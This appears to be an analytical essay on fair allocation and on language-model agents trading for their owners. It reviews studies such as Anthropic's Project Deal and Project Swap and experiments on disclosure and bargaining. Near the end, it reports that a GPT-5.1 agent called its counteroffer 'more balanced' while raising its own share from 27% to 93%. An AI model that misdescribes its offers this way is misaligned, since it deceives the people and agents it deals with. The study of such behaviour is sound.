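Some information about the agents makes much better guarantees possible. If agents' total values for all the goods differ by at most a factor of λ, Huang and colleagues' algorithm falls short of the best Nash welfare by a factor that grows only a little faster than the logarithm of λ*N*. If the agents' utilities at the Nash optimum differ by at most a factor of μ, this factor grows roughly with the square of the logarithm of μ, regardless of the number of agents.

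For each new good, this kind of algorithm estimates the value each agent will get from all the other goods, then divides the new good to maximise the product of the estimated totals. In the example, knowing that A's and B's values each total 10 would be enough to find the optimum, because values of 8 and 6 today would imply values of 2 and 4 tomorrow. With many goods still to come, the algorithm could infer much less from the totals. The first guarantee also depends on the agents' units, so a provider whose agents report on different scales would have to predict their totals and rescale their reports. All these results assume honest reports.

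With credits, the agents do the forecasting, and they usually know more about their own work than the provider does. But one agent's poor forecast can hurt others. If A wrongly expects to need tomorrow's time as much as today's, it may spend only half its budget today. If B still spends 0.2 today and 0.8 tomorrow, A's utility falls from 6.67 to 6.48, while B's falls from 5 to 4.18. The product of their utilities is then 27.1, which is less than a provider with no forecast achieves by counting what each agent already has.

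## What happens when language-model agents trade

In the calculations so far, A and B knew exactly what their owners wanted. A language-model agent has to work this out, often from a short chat, and then usually haggles in ordinary language. Researchers have watched such agents trade for real people and in laboratory markets where the best possible outcome can be calculated.

### Project Deal

*Project Deal* (2026) describes a second-hand market that 69 Anthropic employees joined for a week in December 2025. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each of them for under ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. The answers became instructions for that person's agent. Each person had a budget of $100 and kept whatever their agent did not spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without consulting anyone.

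Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person's agent had an even chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. One of the all-Opus runs was real, meaning that people exchanged the goods afterward. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Participants learned which run was real only after answering a survey about all four.

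| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal (scale of 1 to 7) | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

(A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the model made no difference. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.)

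The average price was about $20, so the stronger model gained more than a tenth of that, whether it was buying or selling. The gap was much larger in some sales. A Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, and an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Everyone had the same $100, much like the equal sums of currency that Tomašev and colleagues propose, but this did not cancel the difference in ability.

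Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. Much of this $5.55 difference probably comes from which items the different pairs traded, since Anthropic estimates a difference of only $2.45 for the same item. Even the $2.45 may be slightly too high, because Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities.

A higher price shifts money from the buyer to the seller without changing their total gain, but it can move a deal far from the Nash optimum, which maximizes the product of their gains. Suppose a seller would accept $8 for an item and a buyer would pay up to $16. At $12 each gains $4, and the product is 16. If the price is $2.68 higher, the total gain is still $8 but the product falls to 8.8. Project Deal's results are about prices, so they can't show how often this happened. Measuring the distance from the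 Nash optimum also requires knowing what each side would have accepted.

### Owners who did not notice

Participants also rated the fairness of each deal on a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model did not notice their disadvantage, and warns that inequality between owners could grow unnoticed.

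The ratings are weaker evidence for this than they appear. An average of 4, the scale's midpoint, labeled "fair", could come from deals that were all fair or from equal numbers of deals that were unfair in opposite directions. The survey also asked people to rank their results from the four runs. Among the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run. In a sample this small, the difference would be statistically significant only if at least 20 people preferred the Opus run, so the survey doesn't rule out that people noticed a modest difference.

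The participants could compare what happened with and without the better model, which owners in a real market could not do. If the participants could hardly tell the difference, an owner who sees only one outcome has little chance of noticing it. This is also a problem for the envy test, because an owner may envy a rival's bundle after seeing that it is better, but an owner who overpaid by $2.45 has nothing to compare the price with.

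The 69 volunteers were Anthropic employees trading with colleagues, and one asked for an agent that would seem nice and not haggle. Agents would probably face harder bargaining from strangers or companies, so the gap between strong and weak models could well be larger in an ordinary market. Only 52 of the volunteers finished the survey.

Telling agents to bargain aggressively made no significant difference. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher prices they had asked for in their interviews. Participants chose their own instructions, so this is not a clean test of the effect of instructions. Anthropic notes that its result is in some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which people's prompts affected how their agents performed.

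### Project Swap and missing information

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade with the others. Each participant also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could compare the participant's ranking with the agent's.

The two rankings agreed on 61% of pairs. Ten books make 45 pairs, and guessing would get half of them right, so the chat helped the agent get about five more right. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. The agent was still wrong about nearly two pairs in five, although some of the disagreement may come from the person's own uncertainty about books they have not read.

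The agents traded well given what they knew, and the market fell short mainly because they lacked information about their owners. Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The reruns are better evidence than Project Deal because Anthropic chose the instructions in them.

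In the worked example, misjudging an owner's values can do more harm than clumsy trading. Suppose B's agent knows that its owner prefers accelerator time to data but takes the values to be 9 and 1 instead of 6 and 4. A provider that maximises the product of the reported utilities then gives the data feed to A. The true utilities are 5 for A and 3.75 for B, so their product is 18.75, compared with 33.3 at the Nash optimum and 25 under an equal split. Two agents that knew the right values and stopped after the first simple trade, a half share of data for a quarter of a unit of accelerator time, reached a product of 33.

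B's agent in this example ranks everything correctly, but a ranking doesn't show how much more someone prefers one book to another. An agent that agreed with its owner on all 45 pairs might therefore still trade badly. For the same reason, Project Swap can't show how far its trades were from the Nash optimum.

An agent needs to know what its owner already has as well as what they like. One Project Deal agent understood its owner's tastes remarkably well, but it bought him a snowboard without knowing he already owned an identical one.

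### Agreements that leave value behind

Even when researchers specify the agents' values, so that missing information about owners no longer matters, the agents may still reach poor deals. *Mind or Message?* (2026) tested this in negotiations over several issues at once. Its 160 pairs of agents reached agreement 96% of the time, in about six turns on average, and their conversations looked competent. But only 0.7% of the agreements were Pareto efficient, and the average deal lost 20.5% of the value that the two sides could have had together.

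Each negotiation included an issue on which both agents wanted the same thing. They only had to notice that they agreed, but they failed to in 77% of deals. The study's baseline package lost 24.1% of the possible value in the same scenarios, and the agents' negotiating recovered less than four percentage points of it. Human negotiators also tend to assume that the other side wants the opposite of what they want, but the agents made this mistake without any feelings of rivalry to explain it.

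Almost none of these deals can have been at the Nash optimum, because the Nash optimum is always Pareto efficient. A company that tracked only the success rate would see an excellent result, 96%, and miss the inefficiency.

It is less clear how much a more capable model helps. Anthropic says its price results in Project Deal are similar to what Zhu, Sun and colleagues found in 2025 about how model size affects negotiating ability. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, found that less capable models differed from more capable ones in how often they made irrational choices, but how much each side won depended on which company had made the model. An owner who pays for a more capable agent may therefore get fewer irrational choices but not a larger share of the gains.

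### When agents know each other's values

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested whether telling such agents what the other side wants helps them. They ran ten models in three kinds of market, with two or more copies of the same model playing against one another. The researchers told every agent to maximise its own gains, and they themselves knew all the true values.

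In the first market, two agents exchanged units of two resources. In the second, a buyer and a seller bargained over the price of a single good. The third was a double auction in which three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same time, without talking. With *coarse* information, agents learned the other side's order of preference, except in bargaining, where they learned only whether any price would benefit both sides. With *full* information, they learned all the exact values.

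| Market and measure | Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange: share of possible total gains | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| | GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |
| Bargaining: Nash score | GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| | Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Auction: share of possible total gains | GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
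| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| | Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |

The damage was greatest in the auctions. Two agents that know each other's exact values should in theory trade easily, but they can fail because they must name a price simultaneously and many prices would work. If a good costs the seller $40 and is worth $100 to the buyer, any price in between is a Nash equilibrium as long as both name it. A seller who knows about the $100 may ask for $85, while a buyer who knows about the $40 may offer $55, and then there is no trade. An agent that knows only its own value can't target the other's limit so precisely.

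This is roughly what happened. With full information, sellers running on every model asked for more above their costs, and buyers running on nine of the ten models offered further below their values. The rules still matched the right buyers with the right sellers. The Opus 5.5 agents would have captured over 99% of the possible gains if every profitable matched pair had traded, but the buyer's offer was often below the seller's asking price, so the trade failed. The worst losses were in markets where even the least valuable worthwhile trade had a large gap between the buyer's value and the seller's cost.

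Human traders do much better in a double auction when they can revise their prices. Aldridge recounts experiments from 1962 in which people reached nearly full efficiency almost immediately without knowing anyone else's values. Erdogan and colleagues' agents had only one chance to set a price, so their losses may reflect the one-shot format more than markets in general.

### Capturing a larger share of a smaller gain

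In the exchange of two resources, knowing the other agent's exact values sometimes helped an agent take a larger share of a smaller total. Suppose A and B start with an equal split, and A will give up its half of the data feed for anything over an eighth of a unit of accelerator time. If B knows A's exact values, it can offer barely more than an eighth, and the trade increases total utility by 1.25. If B offered a third of a unit, total utility would increase by 1.67, but all of the increase would go to A. When B knows only that A prefers accelerator time, it can't find A's limit as easily, so a more generous offer is safer.

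Erdogan and colleagues counted counteroffers of this kind, which raise the proposer's gain but lower both the other agent's gain and the total. In markets where the second agent had the better opportunity to make them, full information raised the average number GPT-6 Sol made per negotiation from 0.63 to 1.50. The second agent's share of the possible total rose by 11 percentage points, and the first agent's fell by 22.5. Claude Sonnet 5 also made such counteroffers, but it still did better with full information because the exact values helped it find good trades it had otherwise missed.

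Exact values become more useful as the number of resources grows. With ten resources, the number of possible exchanges is very large, and nine of the ten models achieved higher total gains with full information. GPT-5.1's result rose from 63.8% to 80.4% of the maximum. This effect may also explain why the agents in *Mind or Message?*, which had several issues to settle, did much worse than agents exchanging just two resources.

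These percentages measure total gains, which the sum rule maximises. A market could score 100% even if one agent took nearly all the gains. Only the bargaining experiment directly measures distance from the Nash optimum.

### How close bargaining came to the Nash optimum

Every deal between a given buyer and seller creates the same total gain, and only the price determines how they divide it. If the good is worth v to the buyer and costs the seller c, the *Nash score* of a price p is

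4(v − p)(p − c)/(v − c)².

The score is 1 when the two agents split the gain equally, which is the Nash optimum if neither gains anything without a deal. A 75% to 25% split scores 0.75, a 95% to 5% split scores 0.19, and no deal scores 0.

With six messages, full information raised the share of Grok 4.7's negotiations that ended in a deal from 80% to 100%, but the average Nash score of those deals fell from 0.89 to 0.17. Someone tracking only completed sales would have seen this as progress. The best offer made during a negotiation still averaged 0.97, very close to an equal split, but the agents rejected or replaced it.

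When the agents could exchange only two messages, one made an offer and the other could accept or refuse. If both parties are self-interested and know all the values, the Nash equilibrium is for the first to demand almost everything and the second to accept, because a little is better than nothing. GPT-5.1 came very close to this with full information: its sellers took 97.3% of the gain when they made the offer and 0.4% when the buyer did. Such deals are about as far from the Nash optimum as a deal can be.

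Longer conversations helped most models. Under full information, increasing the number of messages from two to six raised the average score of Claude Opus 5.5's deals from 0.24 to 0.92 and GPT-6 Sol's from 0.06 to 0.83. With six messages, seven of the ten models did better under full information than under coarse information. So disclosing the same information can move agents closer to the Nash optimum or further from it, depending on the model and how many messages the agents can exchange.

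Each bargaining figure comes from 30 negotiations, two for each of 15 combinations of cost and value, with each side starting once. The margins of error reflect differences between markets but not the chance that a model might act differently in the same market a second time, so the size of any single result is uncertain. The general pattern seems more reliable, since some of it appeared again when different models faced each other. In the auctions, all six pairings of models that Erdogan and colleagues tested did worse with full information.

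### Agents that insist on a fair deal

Erdogan and colleagues told their agents to pursue their own gains, but an owner could instead tell an agent to be fair. In *Sharing the Road* (2026), two agents bargain over how much road space human-driven and autonomous vehicles should each get.

| Instructions | Negotiations that ended in agreement |
|---|---|
| Both agents aggressive | 32% |
| Only the agent for human-driven vehicles fair | 55% |
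| Only the agent for autonomous vehicles fair | 84% |
| Both agents fair | 99% |

Instructions clearly mattered here, although they made little difference to prices in Project Deal. The agents in Project Deal were fairly agreeable by default, and one that met a stubborn seller could look for another, whereas two agents that share one road have nobody else to deal with.

The fair agents agreed faster, in 1.1 rounds on average instead of 3.8, but they seem to have left some of the road space unused because both sides made concessions. The result was therefore not Pareto efficient. However, the aggressive agents failed to agree in over two-thirds of negotiations, so leaving a little road unused seems a reasonable trade-off for reaching agreement.

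The fair agents succeeded because they were willing to compromise. Agents that insist on exactly what a fairness rule prescribes may fail to trade, even if they use the same rule. Suppose A and B both want the Nash optimum and would get nothing without an agreement. B's values are 6 and 4, so it offers A 83% of the accelerator time. But A wrongly estimates B's values at 5.5 and 4.5, which would make A's share 91% at the Nash optimum, so A rejects the offer as unfair. If neither compromises, they don't trade, even though both would be much better off if A got any share between 83% and 91%.

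A mistake in the other direction would do no harm. If A thought B's values were 7 and 3, it would ask for only 71%, and B would agree. Problems arise when the two claims add up to more than there is. People often misjudge what is fair in their own favour, and if agents do the same, fairness rules could block a lot of trade. An agent can protect itself by treating its estimate as a range and accepting any offer inside it.

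Even if agents calculate perfectly, some standards of fairness are too strict for a market with private values. *On the Efficiency of Fair and Truthful Trade Mechanisms* (2025) shows that requiring a buyer and a seller to expect equal gains can eliminate most of the gains from trade when the two are in very different positions. A seller that doesn't know the buyer's value can expect only a limited gain. If the buyer expects to gain far more, the only way to equalize their gains is to prevent some trades.

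The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule reduces the total gain much less because it equalises the fraction each side gets of its best possible gain. In the paper's example, a price of 0.2 gives the seller an expected gain of 0.16 and the buyer 0.32. Each gain is 64% of the most that side could expect, and together they come to 96% of the largest possible total.

### One agent for every owner

If owners lose out because their agents are weaker, a provider could make everyone use the same agent. Sivan and colleagues describe such a market inside Google, where one program bids for chips on behalf of all the teams. In two of Project Deal's markets, every agent ran on Opus, so nobody could lose out by having a weaker model.

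But equally able agents do not always get equal results. In Erdogan and colleagues' experiments, the buyer and seller were copies of the same model. With full information and six messages, Grok 4.7 sellers took 98.7% of the gain when they opened the bargaining and 17.4% when the buyer did. A provider could flip a coin to decide who opens. Over many deals of similar size, a seller would then average 58% of the gains, and the product of the two sides' average shares would be about 97% of its maximum. That may satisfy companies whose agents trade every hour, but it would not satisfy someone selling a single bicycle.

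Rival owners might also distrust an agent that works for both of them, with good reason if the provider earns money from the sales. Agents that share a model also tend to make the same mistakes, as happened in the price experiments with sellers. An owner who has paid for a better agent would lose its benefit. This last objection seems weak for prices, because the better prices in Project Deal came at other participants' expense. It is stronger if the better model also found worthwhile deals that the weaker one missed.

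### Reports instead of haggling

A provider could also collect each agent's values and compute the allocation itself instead of letting the agents haggle. Erdogan and colleagues tried something similar with a mediator that proposed the exchange with the largest total gains and let both agents accept or refuse it. The results were nearly optimal when the mediator had exact values. But when agents negotiated directly on the same markets, they did better with coarse information about each other's values than with exact information.

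The mediator maximised the sum, but it could as easily maximise the product. A more serious problem is that the researchers supplied the true values. In a real market the agents would report them, and B can raise its utility from 5 to almost 6.25 by imitating A. But Aldridge classes bargaining over a posted price among the designs that give up truthfulness, so the market would not lose honesty by moving from haggling to central reports.

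A central mechanism also can't correct an honest but mistaken report, so the error affects the allocation. In conversation, another agent may catch the mistake. In one of Erdogan and colleagues' negotiations, a GPT-5.1 agent asserted that no beneficial trade existed, but a Gemini agent challenged this and secured the best possible exchange.

The mechanism needs a list of goods before anyone can report values. In Project Deal, one employee offered a free day with her dog, which no catalogue would have included, and another employee's agent accepted after a long discussion. Reporting values centrally seems right for standard goods such as chips and data feeds, but agents will probably still haggle over one-off items.

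### Learning more about owners

Project Swap's results suggest that effort may be best directed at finding out what owners want. An agent need not rely on a five-minute chat if its owner has already written about similar things. In *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks*, Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of products and books, along with each user's past reviews, and asked it to predict what the user would choose. With no special training, it did about as well as a conventional recommendation system trained on around a million purchases or ratings. Combining the text with the purchase or rating data worked better than using either alone.

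The researchers attribute this to the content of reviews. A reviewer's remark about disliking slow openings applies to every novel, while a purchase records only one choice. The result is promising for agents that trade books or headphones, but less useful for a company's agent deciding how much accelerator time a data feed is worth, because nobody has reviewed that choice. To bargain, an agent also needs to know how much its owner would pay, and predicting the owner's choices does not provide that number.

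An agent that knows more about its owner can also reveal more to the other side. A seller would benefit from learning that a buyer who hopes to pay $500 would go up to $1,000. Better information also helps some owners more than others, especially those who have left a long record online or have time to explain themselves. A provider could reduce this inequality by asking everyone the same few questions about strength of preference, such as how much data they would give up for another hour of computing.

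### Telling the other side less

A provider can also limit what agents learn about one another. Several strong models captured nearly all the gains from exchanging two resources when they shared only rankings, which also gave them less room to exploit the other side. In the game described in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), users must explicitly tell their agent if they want it to reveal their exact values to the other side, which seems a sensible default for any agent.

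Hiding values won't suit every market. Claude Sonnet 5 achieved 86% of the possible gains with full information and 72% with rankings. When Sonnet 5 agents bargained over price with less than full information, they sometimes tried to accept offers that would have left them worse off than no deal. This happened in 8.9% of negotiations when they knew nothing about the other side's value, in 5.6% when they knew only whether a profitable price existed, and never when they had full information. So hiding values may protect the owners of some agents but hurt owners whose agents are worse at finding good deals.

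A rule against disclosure is also hard to enforce when agents can talk, because they can reveal or misstate their values in any sentence. One GPT-5.1 agent called its counteroffer "more balanced" when it raised its own share from 27% to 93%, though the other agent objected and got a fairer deal.

The right amount of disclosure therefore depends on the goods, the number of messages and the models that owners use. A provider could find this amount by rerunning its own past markets with different rules, as Anthropic reran its book trades with different models and instructions. The provider would have to repeat the tests whenever many owners switched to a new model.
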